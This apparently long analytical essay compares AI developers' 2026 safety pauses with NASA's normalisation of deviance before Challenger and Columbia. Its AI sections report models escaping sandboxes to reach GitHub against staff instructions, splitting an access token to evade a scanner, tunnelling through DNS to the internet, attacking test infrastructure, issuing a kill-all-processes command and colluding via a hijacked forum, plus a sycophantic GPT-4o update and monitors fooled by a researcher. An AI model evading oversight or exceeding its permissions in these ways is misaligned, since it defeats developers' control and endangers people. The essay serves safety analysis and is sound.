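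The favourable user test was weak evidence because a sycophantic model would also have pleased its users. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, so the test partly measured the approval that OpenAI had just trained the model to win. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were the only evidence from a different kind of check.

OpenAI could have held the update for a few days and asked the testers for examples of what felt wrong, though blocking every release that makes a tester uneasy would be impractical. Instead, it completed the rollout on 25 April, recognised the problem on 27 April and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On 28 April it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

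At the time, OpenAI used its evaluations of deception and hallucination more to track progress than to block launches. It promised that behavioural problems could stop future releases, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user tests looked good.

### Internal use of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a pause that began before the attack on Hugging Face. The pause involved a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave some employees access to it and monitored what happened.

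In one evaluation, OpenAI staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The task's public instructions said to submit them to GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed the public instructions, and spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so it could reach GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries.

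In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because the model's code contained an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces, reassembled them when the program ran, and said openly that this was to get round the scanner. A control that checks each action separately can easily miss a plan like this.

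OpenAI paused internal use and built new evaluations from the failures. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low severity.

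The replay covered only failures that OpenAI had designed the safeguards around, and the severity ratings are debatable. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine. The loss would probably have been small, but only a chance timeout prevented it.

The post appeared on 20 July, the day OpenAI's responders linked their own agents to Hugging Face. It reported no serious circumvention of safeguards since internal use had resumed. This may well have been true, because the claim covered only internal use and the attack took place in an evaluation. But OpenAI had learned from the earlier failures that this type of model needed close monitoring, and it had not applied that lesson to its hacking evaluations.

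### The August and September pauses

After the attack, OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running on research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each type of work separately. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to more secure systems first.

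OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it monitored. Experts estimated that investigating the attack took $4 million to $15 million of computing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), although the total is unknown.

On 20 September, a gap in one of OpenAI's new network controls gave an agent internet access. OpenAI said it had designed the controls so that one compromised program or service would not be enough to allow this. According to OpenAI's account in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the agent was searching an offline copy of the web to identify the writer of a blog post. When its searches failed, it found that it could pass messages to the internet through DNS, the system that looks up the addresses of websites. It asked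 an outside chatbot for the capital of France, received the right answer, and sent 18 more questions, including four about how to get wider access to the web.

The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether it was meant to. By OpenAI's own account, they stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, which supports California's allegation of a delay. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. Its safety case had wrongly assumed that the agent could not reach the live internet.

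OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model, although the reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour. The decision was unusually firm, and it suggests that OpenAI could not remove the tendency just by fixing the reward.

OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. That document gives the length of the pause as 11 days, which counts from the day of the incident. The wider pause began somewhat later, so it may have been shorter.

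OpenAI had made restarting conditional on confirming that it had closed the gap and testing its defences further. It used teams of AI agents to attack its own research systems. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they found. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would notice.

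OpenAI now runs training without live internet access, using stored copies of websites. This is a more substantial change than another round of repairs, though it also depends on containment. OpenAI intends to keep the restriction until better safeguards justify lifting it. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company did not explain what those safeguards would be.

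OpenAI both set the conditions and judged that it had met them. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

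Anthropic's pause was narrower. In its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It did this six months after giving up its general promise to pause, so a company can evidently stop some work without such a promise, at least briefly.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

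On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Later tests gave stronger evidence of this ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

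In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI was responsible for both judgements under the framework. The company planned to limit access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, and later extend it to people who defend computer systems.

The safeguards had to deal with both criminals misusing Astra and unauthorised actions by Astra itself. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% got past its refusals. An attacker with ten different methods, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore relies on other safeguards as well, such as automated classifiers and account monitoring.

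OpenAI tested for unauthorised actions by giving the model the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI based the test on behaviour seen in July, so the results are good evidence mainly about that behaviour.

Restricted release can also hinder legitimate users. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the safeguards may mistakenly slow or stop work unrelated to hacking.

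OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI had praised the model's predecessor, Astra, for staying within its scope. In 2025 OpenAI had used such behavioural tests mainly to track progress, so this decision suggests that the promise it made after the GPT-4o update has had some effect. But the news came during the September pause, when OpenAI was under heavy public criticism, so the test result may not have been the only reason for the decision.

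### Shlegeris's forecast

Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, warned in 2024 that a developer might keep using a model even after catching it trying to escape. He argued this in the post *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* and discussed it on Consistently Candid's *#14 Buck Shlegeris on AI control*. Redwood's own essay *Catching AIs red-handed* had called it plausible that developers would adopt a policy of shutting down any model they caught.

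Shlegeris expects that by the time a model can make a serious escape attempt, it will be doing much of the company's work, so each day without it will be expensive. The events of July partly support this premise of his argument. According to OpenAI (2026), the research prototype that it locked away after the attack was never intended for release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product that also took part, stayed in use. OpenAI has a reasonable defence, since it believes that its safeguards for released models would have prevented the attack. Even so, it gave up the model that was cheaper to lose. But OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was nearly ready for sale, and this counts against the premise.

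Shlegeris also expects the evidence to be ambiguous, because a model that does an enormous amount of work will do many strange things, and sceptics can dismiss one escape attempt as an error or an imitation of science fiction. The evidence in 2026 was harder to dismiss because hundreds of agents took part in one attack and similar behaviour recurred in September. OpenAI itself called the behaviour misalignment. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shlegeris proposed reducing the ambiguity by varying the circumstances, making the escape appear to succeed, and watching what the model does next.

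Those who want to continue can also argue that stopping would let a rival get ahead, which is very close to the reason Anthropic gave for changing its policy in February. However, OpenAI paused in September without waiting for its rivals to do the same. That pause lasted only eleven days, so it doesn't show that a company would accept a pause of many months.

Shlegeris expects developers to train against the bad behaviour, add some monitoring and carry on. This describes 2026 fairly well. OpenAI restored access to its long-running model after retraining it and adding a monitor, and it resumed frontier training in October after strengthening containment. OpenAI did not first have to establish why the September agent had sought internet access.

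The forecast therefore underestimated developers' willingness to stop briefly and to give up a particular model, but was more accurate about their willingness to resume similar work within weeks. The events of 2026 tested the forecast only partly. In Shlegeris's scenario, a model tries to copy itself out of the company's control, whereas the July agents were mainly trying to cheat on a test. Developers also did not yet depend on their models as much as he imagined, so they lost less by stopping.

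### Private results and public incidents

Developers sometimes stop work before the public knows about a problem. OpenAI paused internal use of its long-running model because of what its own staff saw, and a private alert led to the September pause. But OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update after users had experienced the problem. The August pause followed a public attack, although OpenAI also cited its tests of Astra. Anthropic found its incidents itself, but it started looking two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

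OpenAI's pauses also became broader after the attack. The earlier pause covered the internal use of one model, while those in August and September covered training on several of its best models. Stronger evidence of danger or public pressure could explain the change, but their effects are hard to separate because the attack increased both.

The known cases are also a biased sample, because developers choose when to disclose most of them. OpenAI announced the pause of its long-running model only after it had a solution to describe, and it announced the end of the September pause three weeks late. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that OpenAI also waited weeks to disclose that its agents had taken over the forum to communicate with one another. OpenAI is now working on a framework for disclosing misalignment incidents.

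The public is least likely to learn of cases in which managers overrule a concern and nothing bad happens. If the GPT-4o update had been only slightly sycophantic, outsiders would probably never have learned that testers had doubts. Developers may also quietly drop bad models early, which would make them look less cautious than they are. To estimate how often a worrying result stops a release, an outsider would need a record of every such result.

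## How organisations come to accept recurring warnings

When managers overrule a concern and nothing bad happens, they have a precedent for accepting it. The same concern often comes back, and it may then worry them less. Diane Vaughan traced this process in the records of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

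In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. "Deviance" means a departure from what the design or procedure leads people to expect, and does not imply misconduct. NASA's managers followed their rules for accepting risks, and Vaughan concludes that the launch was a disastrous mistake by people who believed it was safe.

### The cycle

The process starts when a flight reveals a sign of trouble, such as damage to a part that the designers expected to stay intact. Engineers analyse the damage and conclude that the design can tolerate it, perhaps with a small fix. Managers formally accept the risk, and the next flight returns safely. When the damage recurs, the engineers compare it with the damage already accepted instead of with the original design, so slightly worse damage looks like a small step.

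Small increases in the damage that reviewers accept can add up quickly. If they accept any damage up to 20% worse than the worst they have accepted before, then after five such decisions their limit could be about two and a half times the original, even though no single decision raised it by more than 20%. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), from the official inquiry into the loss of a second shuttle, compares NASA's growing record of tolerated damage to an elastic waistband.

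### Five years of damaged seals

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters in segments. Two rubber O-rings at each joint, a primary and a secondary as backup, were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping. According to the design, the gas should not have damaged either ring.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Engineers found erosion on a primary O-ring after the second shuttle flight | They judged that the joint could tolerate it |
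| December 1982 | NASA rated the joint "Criticality 1", meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle | Managers approved a waiver and flights continued |
| January 1985 | After three unusually cold nights on the launch pad, gas eroded a primary ring and reached the secondary | Engineers noted that the secondary ring was undamaged and that such cold was unlikely to recur |
| Later in 1985 | Gas eroded a secondary ring | NASA imposed a restriction on launches, then waived it before each flight |
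| December 1985 | Erosion had become common | NASA closed the problem in its reporting system |

*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers found erosion on primary O-rings after 14 of the 24 missions before the Challenger accident, including nine of the last ten. The people responsible took the last figure, which would probably have alarmed an outsider, as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted. One of the booster managers later explained that "the risk of O-ring erosion was accepted and indeed expected", so NASA no longer treated erosion as an anomaly to resolve before the next flight.

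Vaughan returned to the case in a chapter of NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), where she identified three patterns that made the warnings seem less serious. Undamaged flights often followed damaged ones, which led engineers to think that they had fixed the problem. Some damage occurred in such unusual conditions that they did not expect it again, and other damage occurred so often that it became routine. An organisation that interprets results in these three ways can explain away almost any sequence of them.

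NASA's engineers also worked on an experimental vehicle that had anomalies on every mission, and they examined O-ring incidents one at a time. As the earlier example of combining signals showed, a team that starts from the same low estimate of risk each time can stay calm however many warnings arrive.

Schedule pressure made it harder for NASA to stop shuttle flights. *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2024) traces this pressure to a political bargain. NASA won approval for the shuttle by convincing Congress that the programme would essentially pay its own way, and based the budget on a launch rate it never achieved. An engineer who wanted a delay therefore needed data that clearly showed a serious threat. When NASA had such data, it did stop flights, sometimes for months, for example after it found a cracked fuel duct. The pressure seems to have had the most effect on decisions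 about ambiguous problems like the O-rings.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, NASA and Thiokol staff held a three-hour teleconference about the next morning's forecast of 31°F (about −1°C). Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber O-rings would not seal the joints properly and argued against launching. NASA's managers asked for evidence, but the engineers had no adequate data on O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the joint temperature on the coldest earlier flight. After a private discussion, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and recommended launching.

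Engineers normally have to show that a flight is safe, but by then NASA and Thiokol were requiring them to show that it was unsafe. They lacked the data to do so. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had realised in 1985 that they needed better information on cold and O-ring erosion. The work remained a low priority because NASA had already classed the erosion as acceptable and thought the cold unlikely to return. The earlier judgement that the risk was small had therefore helped prevent anyone from collecting evidence that might have overturned it.

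### What the temperature data showed

The engineers did have one useful set of data, the damage found after earlier flights, but in the discussions before the launch the participants compared temperatures only for flights with damage. Seven flights, at temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, had damage to the O-rings in the field joints, the type of joint that later failed on Challenger. (The count of 14 flights also includes damage to a different type of joint near the nozzle.) On a chart of these seven flights alone, damage appears at both ends of the temperature range, and it is hard to see that cold makes damage more likely.

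The undamaged flights show the pattern, as this table of the 23 flights with usable records makes clear.

| Joint temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage | Share with damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 66–81°F | 3 | 16 | 16% |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the 23 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been 7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20, or about 1 in 250. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the cutoff of four flights was chosen after seeing the data. An engineer could have done the calculation in a few minutes that evening.

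In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) estimated the risk of disaster. They used logistic regression to estimate how the probability of joint damage changed with temperature, then combined this with the chances of the later failures needed to destroy a joint. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F and at least 2% at 60°F. On these estimates, waiting for a warmer day would have removed most of the risk, but the joint was dangerous in mild weather too, because a 2% risk means an average of one lost shuttle in 50 launches.

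The 13% figure depends on extending the curve 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight. In a later reanalysis, Jackson found that the confidence interval for Challenger's launch ran from one damaged O-ring to all six. Unlike the engineers in 1986, the analysts also knew that an O-ring failure had destroyed the shuttle. The engineers could not have determined from the data exactly how dangerous the launch was, but they could have seen that cold was associated with damage and that nobody knew how much worse the damage would be at 31°F, which would have been a good reason to wait.

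NASA did not usually use evidence in this way. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) partly blames the accident on NASA's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis, and quotes a former head of reliability at the agency saying "statistics don't count for anything".

### Near misses that feel like successes

A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each shuttle flight had a 20% chance of disaster, the probability of 24 safe flights in a row would be about 0.5%. At a 4% chance of disaster, it would be 38%. NASA's 24 safe flights before Challenger were therefore strong evidence against a loss rate of 20%, but weak evidence against a rate of 4%, which would still have been unacceptable. The eroded O-rings were more informative than the safe flights because they showed how close some flights had come to failure.

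Laboratory experiments suggest that people tend to give a safe outcome too much weight when they judge the decisions that led to it. In the first study in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA staff rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure, or a near miss in which luck averted a failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the one with the success, and both well above the one who failed. Someone whose bad decision is saved by luck may therefore get credit for it and repeat it.

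A second set of studies tested how near misses affect people's own choices. Participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on despite a forecast dust storm. Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same failure data, and one group also read a paragraph about past near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. The researchers attribute this to felt risk, which was lower in that group even though the calculated risk was the same for both.

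In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) examined when a near miss makes people complacent and when it makes them act. Their scenarios included a household threatened by a hurricane and an oil rig facing a dangerous storm. Participants took more risks if they saw the earlier event as a disaster that did not happen, and fewer if they saw it as one that almost happened. The same facts can encourage or discourage caution, depending on how someone describes them.

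These were hypothetical choices made by individuals, whereas NASA's reviews involved many people over several years. Data from real missions offer some evidence that organisations behave similarly. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of anomalies on unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. The study found that NASA was better at recognising near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. This is a correlation, so other changes at NASA during those two decades may explain part of it.

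### The first label at General Motors

The first label people give a problem often determines who works on it and how urgently. In February 2014, General Motors began recalling millions of cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could switch off the engine while the car was moving, which also disabled the airbags. Anton Valukas, a lawyer hired by the company, investigated why the recall had taken more than a decade and reported to the board that year.

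Engineers at General Motors knew about the stalling by 2005 but classified it as a matter of customer convenience, because a driver could still steer and brake after the engine stopped. This classification made cost a legitimate reason to reject a repair, and the company turned down several proposed fixes. Instead, it advised dealers to tell customers who complained to take heavy items off their key rings. If the engineers had classified the stalling as a safety defect, different people would have handled it, and cost would have been a much weaker reason not to fix it.

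The engineers who chose the label did not realise that the airbags would stop working. Other staff were investigating crashes in which airbags had failed to inflate, but for years they did not connect these failures to the switch. In 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper suggested the connection in a report on a fatal crash. General Motors had a copy of the report in its files but did not follow it up. A compensation fund set up by the company later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

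People rarely investigate whether an inconvenience is killing anyone, so once General Motors had labelled the problem a "convenience" issue, it did not look for the facts that would have shown the label to be wrong. Unlike NASA, which accepted steadily worse damage over a series of reviews, General Motors made one bad classification early on, and later staff relied on it.

### Columbia and the failure of reform

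NASA classified the kind of damage that later destroyed the shuttle Columbia in a similar way. During launches, pieces of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the shuttle. The designers had expected the forces of launch and re-entry to damage some of its heat-resistant tiles, so they budgeted for replacing them. When foam damaged tiles on the first flight in 1981, NASA therefore treated the damage as a maintenance problem. NASA's volume contrasts this with the O-ring damage, which engineers began to normalise only after it had occurred on a flight.

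In October 2002, a large piece of foam from one part of a space shuttle's fuel tank hit one of its boosters. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, managers had previously classed foam losses from that part of the tank as in-flight anomalies, but this time they gave the problem the lower status of an "action" item. They postponed the deadline for correcting it until after Columbia's next flight. On that flight, in January 2003, foam made a hole in the front edge of Columbia's wing about 82 seconds after launch. During re-entry on 1 February, hot gas entered through the hole, and the shuttle broke up, killing its seven astronauts. NASA had never tested what foam from that part of the tank would do to the front edge of a wing.

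After Challenger, a presidential commission recommended reforms, and NASA carried out many of them. The Board found that managers later undid some of these changes. Under government pressure to save money, they transferred more work to contractors and cut the staff who oversaw it. The schedule was tight again, this time because of a deadline for the International Space Station.

One of the reforms contributed to the new problem. After Challenger, NASA began to label anomalies "in-family" if it had seen similar ones before and "out-of-family" if it had not, so that engineers would give more attention to the unfamiliar ones. Foam damage was familiar, so engineers gave it less attention. The system worked as intended, but how often an anomaly has happened does not show how dangerous it is.

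The O-ring problem had prompted a series of worried memos, but the Board found nothing similar for foam before Columbia's last flight. Engineers raised concerns only after the foam strike, when they wanted to know whether it had damaged the wing, and managers decided that it was no threat. A lack of internal objections is therefore not good evidence that a risk is small, because people may have stopped noticing it.

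The Board's report does not independently confirm Vaughan's theory, because she worked for the Board and largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents. People often treat the report as confirmation because it uses her concept and finds the same pattern in both accidents. The records of downgraded risks and postponed deadlines are stronger evidence, because other researchers can check them without accepting her interpretation.

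Sedlar and colleagues also cite a study by Dillon and others that mapped shuttle anomaly reports before and after each accident. Reports were common on the early missions and fell before each accident. The researchers attribute the fall to normalisation rather than to repairs. The number of reports alone cannot confirm this, because repairs would also reduce it. Managers should therefore check why reports have fallen before they welcome the decline.

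### Evidence from other industries

Sedlar and colleagues reviewed how researchers have applied the concept to high-risk industries such as healthcare, oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation and rail. They searched four databases in February 2021, found 147 different papers and kept 33. From these they identified seven recurring factors:

- desensitisation to risk
- production pressure
- poorly designed procedures or workplaces
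- leadership
- culture
- a lack of bad consequences
- the organisation's response to early warnings

The reviewed papers contain many everyday examples. Some train drivers pass so many cautionary signals that they come to see them as routine. Some clinicians disconnect a patient's monitors before the patient has fully woken from an anaesthetic so that they can prepare the operating room for the next case. Adding a safety measure can also backfire if staff treat it as a complete solution and take more shortcuts elsewhere.

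The factors that papers mentioned varied between industries. Of the 14 papers on healthcare, 11 mentioned production pressure but only three mentioned desensitisation to risk. Eight of the nine papers on the energy and process industries mentioned desensitisation. This might reflect a real difference, or medical researchers might describe the same behaviour in other words.

The review is more useful for surveying ideas about the theory than for showing that the theory is right. Most of the papers were conceptual or relied on secondary data such as accident reports. A single researcher coded the text, the team did not use a formal tool to assess study quality, and it dropped 20 papers whose full text it could not get. Sedlar and colleagues describe their model as preliminary and untested.

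*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites the review as consistent evidence of these dynamics in every sector it examined. This is too strong, because the review included only papers that discussed the normalisation of deviance or of risk. If a researcher looked for the process in a hospital and did not find it, their paper would be less likely to use the term and so less likely to appear in the review. The 33 papers show that researchers find the concept useful in many industries, but not how often the process occurs or leads to an accident.

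### Other explanations of how warnings are missed

Several theories also try to explain why organisations have accidents after apparent warnings. The simplest, which sociologists call the "amoral calculator" model, is that managers knowingly break safety rules when they expect to gain more than they lose. The British sociologist Barry Turner proposed in 1978 that disasters have an incubation period, during which warning signs accumulate but people overlook or misread them because of their beliefs about hazards.

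In 1997, the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how pressure to save money and effort pushes everyday work towards the boundary of safe operation. Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, used the term "practical drift" in 2000 for the way local practice gradually moves away from written rules. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some accidents are unavoidable, or "normal", in complex systems whose parts are so tightly coupled that a fault in one spreads quickly to others.

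| Explanation | Cause of the accident | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation of deviance (Vaughan) | People review a recurring problem and accept it each time | Records show open approvals under an increasingly loose standard |
| Deliberate violation | Managers know the danger and decide that the benefit is worth it | Managers hide what they know, and higher penalties improve their behaviour |
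| Incubation period (Turner) | People overlook or misread accumulating warnings | Different people hold pieces of the answer that nobody has put together |
| Drift towards the boundary (Rasmussen) | Many people adjust their work to save money or effort | An added safety margin gradually disappears as people use it to work faster or more cheaply |
| Practical drift (Snook) | Separate groups adapt the rules to their own work | Each group does well alone, and the failure comes when they have to rely on one another |
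| Normal accidents (Perrow) | Small faults interact in ways that nobody foresaw | Even well-run organisations have accidents, sometimes with no clear warning beforehand |

Snook's main case shows why practical drift needs its own explanation. In 1994, American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two American helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people. The helicopter crews, fighter pilots and controllers had each developed practices that suited their own work. This became dangerous because each group assumed the others were following the written rules, and it could happen without anyone reviewing and accepting a series of near misses.

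The O-ring record fits Vaughan's explanation best, because NASA and Thiokol documented the damage and repeatedly approved further flights. It does not fit Perrow's very well, because one known part failed in a way that engineers had warned about. The General Motors case is closer to Turner's account, because one group knew about the stalls and another knew about the airbags, but for years nobody connected the two. Tighter formal reviews alone might have prevented the Challenger accident but not the deaths at General Motors.

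The explanations can also complement each other. Rasmussen's pressures help explain why standards usually shift towards cheaper practices, while Vaughan's cycle explains how each shift gets official approval. Barkett and colleagues combine Vaughan's concept with Perrow's in their account of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They argue that operators had become used to handling small faults informally, and then faced a combination of faults that their training had not covered.

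The difference between normalisation and deliberate violation matters most for prevention. Larger fines should deter a manager who knows a product is dangerous and expects to profit from selling it. They will have less effect on one who sincerely believes a danger is under control, though they may still persuade the company to pay for more checks. Investigators can look for evidence of what managers believed before the accident. Private calculations of expected deaths or efforts to hide test results would suggest deliberate violation, while openly recorded reasons for accepting a risk would suggest normalisation, as they do in the O-ring case.

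### Hindsight

The most common objection to Vaughan's account is that it relies on hindsight. After an accident, investigators know which part failed, so they can easily find earlier problems with it. The shuttle had anomalies on every mission, so investigators could probably have found documents in which NASA accepted some fault in whichever part had failed in 1986.

Vaughan anticipated part of this objection. In her chapter for NASA, she warns against judging past decisions by their outcomes and tries to describe each one as the engineers saw it at the time. The Board did the same, and rejected the physicist Richard Feynman's comparison of shuttle flights to Russian roulette. A person playing Russian roulette knows that the next shot may be fatal, but NASA's managers did not think they were taking such a risk.

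This approach is fairer to the people involved, but it does not solve the problem of case selection, because Vaughan and the Board started with two disasters and worked backwards. To estimate how dangerous normalisation is, researchers would also need cases in which an organisation accepted a recurring problem and no disaster followed. Some of those organisations may have been right to accept the problem, because the original standard was stricter than necessary. It is often sensible for engineers to revise a standard as they learn from experience.

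One way to judge a recurring problem without relying on the outcome is to check whether the organisation understands why it occurs. According to the Board, NASA's engineers understood what was happening to the O-rings and the foam but never understood why. Engineers have a sound reason to accept damage if they know its cause and have tested how severe it can become, but not if their main reason is that earlier flights survived. Like the temperature data, this check can be used before the next launch. It would still produce some false alarms, but the engineers could resolve many of them by running the missing tests.

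Vaughan's later work partly addresses the selection problem by comparing NASA with American air traffic control. Both were repeatedly short of money and worked to tight schedules, but air traffic control remained much safer, which suggests that pressure alone does not produce disaster. The comparison has limits, because controllers direct standardised aircraft that fly many times a day, whereas the shuttle was an experimental vehicle that flew a few times a year. Controllers therefore get far more feedback on their decisions and can correct small mistakes much sooner.

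### Power

In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argued that Vaughan's account attributes too much to culture and too little to power. Thiokol's engineers did not regard the risk as normal on the night before the launch. They advised against launching, and their own managers overruled them after NASA, the company's most important customer, challenged that advice. One executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. If the accident happened because people with power ignored people without it, attributing it to culture may excuse those who made the decision.

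Vaughan can reply that power is a large part of her explanation. She describes how the White House and Congress limited NASA's budget, how NASA's leaders made promises they could not keep, and how these decisions affected engineers who had no say in them. The Board added that considering context did not remove anyone's individual responsibility.

The objection is more persuasive for the night before the launch than for the previous five years. Before 1985, the engineers who knew the joint best generally agreed that it was safe to fly, and managers could accept the erosion based on their analyses without overruling them. Some of the engineers became seriously worried in 1985, but by then NASA had accepted the damage many times, and the engineers had little evidence about the effects of cold.

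Each view suggests a different remedy. If Thiokol's engineers could have vetoed launches, they would probably have saved Challenger in January 1986, but they would still have approved most of the earlier flights with damaged seals. To stop those flights, NASA would have needed a reviewer who compared each new case of erosion with the original design, which allowed none.

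## Whether AI developers are normalising warnings

In September 2026, Barkett and colleagues argued that AI developers are prone to the kind of drift that led NASA to accept damaged seals. In November, Lemieux and Abouzeid examined the year's incidents and concluded that normalisation at these companies is still a hypothesis. The two positions are compatible because a company can have the conditions that encourage normalisation without yet having normalised any warnings.

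### Four mechanisms

Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms preceded the Challenger launch, the Three Mile Island accident and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, and that all four are present in AI development. They add that the mechanisms operate through ordinary safety procedures, so a company can complete every review and still drift towards disaster. If so, safety teams, evaluations and frameworks offer less protection than they appear to.

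The researchers chose the three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They accept that such cases can show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to failure. Most companies with competitors feel pressure to ship quickly and few cause a disaster, so the argument depends mainly on what happens inside AI companies.

Barkett and colleagues claim that what they call production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, and that people who want caution at AI companies now have to prove their case, as Thiokol's engineers did. Three of the four works they cite for this second claim date from 2014 to 2018, before ChatGPT existed, so those works cannot show how any company reviews its models today. The emails that the New York Times described, in which OpenAI executives reportedly refused to slow down testing, are better evidence. But when OpenAI restricted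 work on Astra in August because it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, it put the burden of proof on those who wanted to continue.

False assurance from past success means treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Each uneventful release then makes it harder to argue for stricter standards. The Hugging Face attack, which Barkett and colleagues mention in this context, shows that containment failed, but it does not show that earlier successes had reassured anyone. To establish that, an investigator would need evidence such as a note from 27 June recording that staff let the run continue because the agents' message board had done no harm so far. OpenAI has not published its reasons for letting the run continue.

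Structural secrecy occurs when division of labour and reporting lines keep information from the people who need it. There is good evidence of this at OpenAI, whose leaders restarted the hacking evaluations in July without knowing about a message board that other staff had seen. However, this is poor evidence that developers are normalising warnings, because the leaders could not have accepted something they had never heard of, and secrecy can lead to an accident without any normalisation.

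Barkett and colleagues consider the erosion of independent oversight perhaps the most advanced of the four. They compare AI developers to Boeing, whose own employees did much of the safety certification that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee. Developers do write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks. But "erosion" implies that oversight used to be stronger, and the evidence for that is mixed. METR published eight reviews of models, monitoring systems or risk reports at Anthropic and OpenAI between March and November 2026. In one, a METR researcher spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, though the monitors would have caught the researcher's plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. However, METR's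 *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists six evaluations of new models in partnership with developers in 2025 and only two in 2026.

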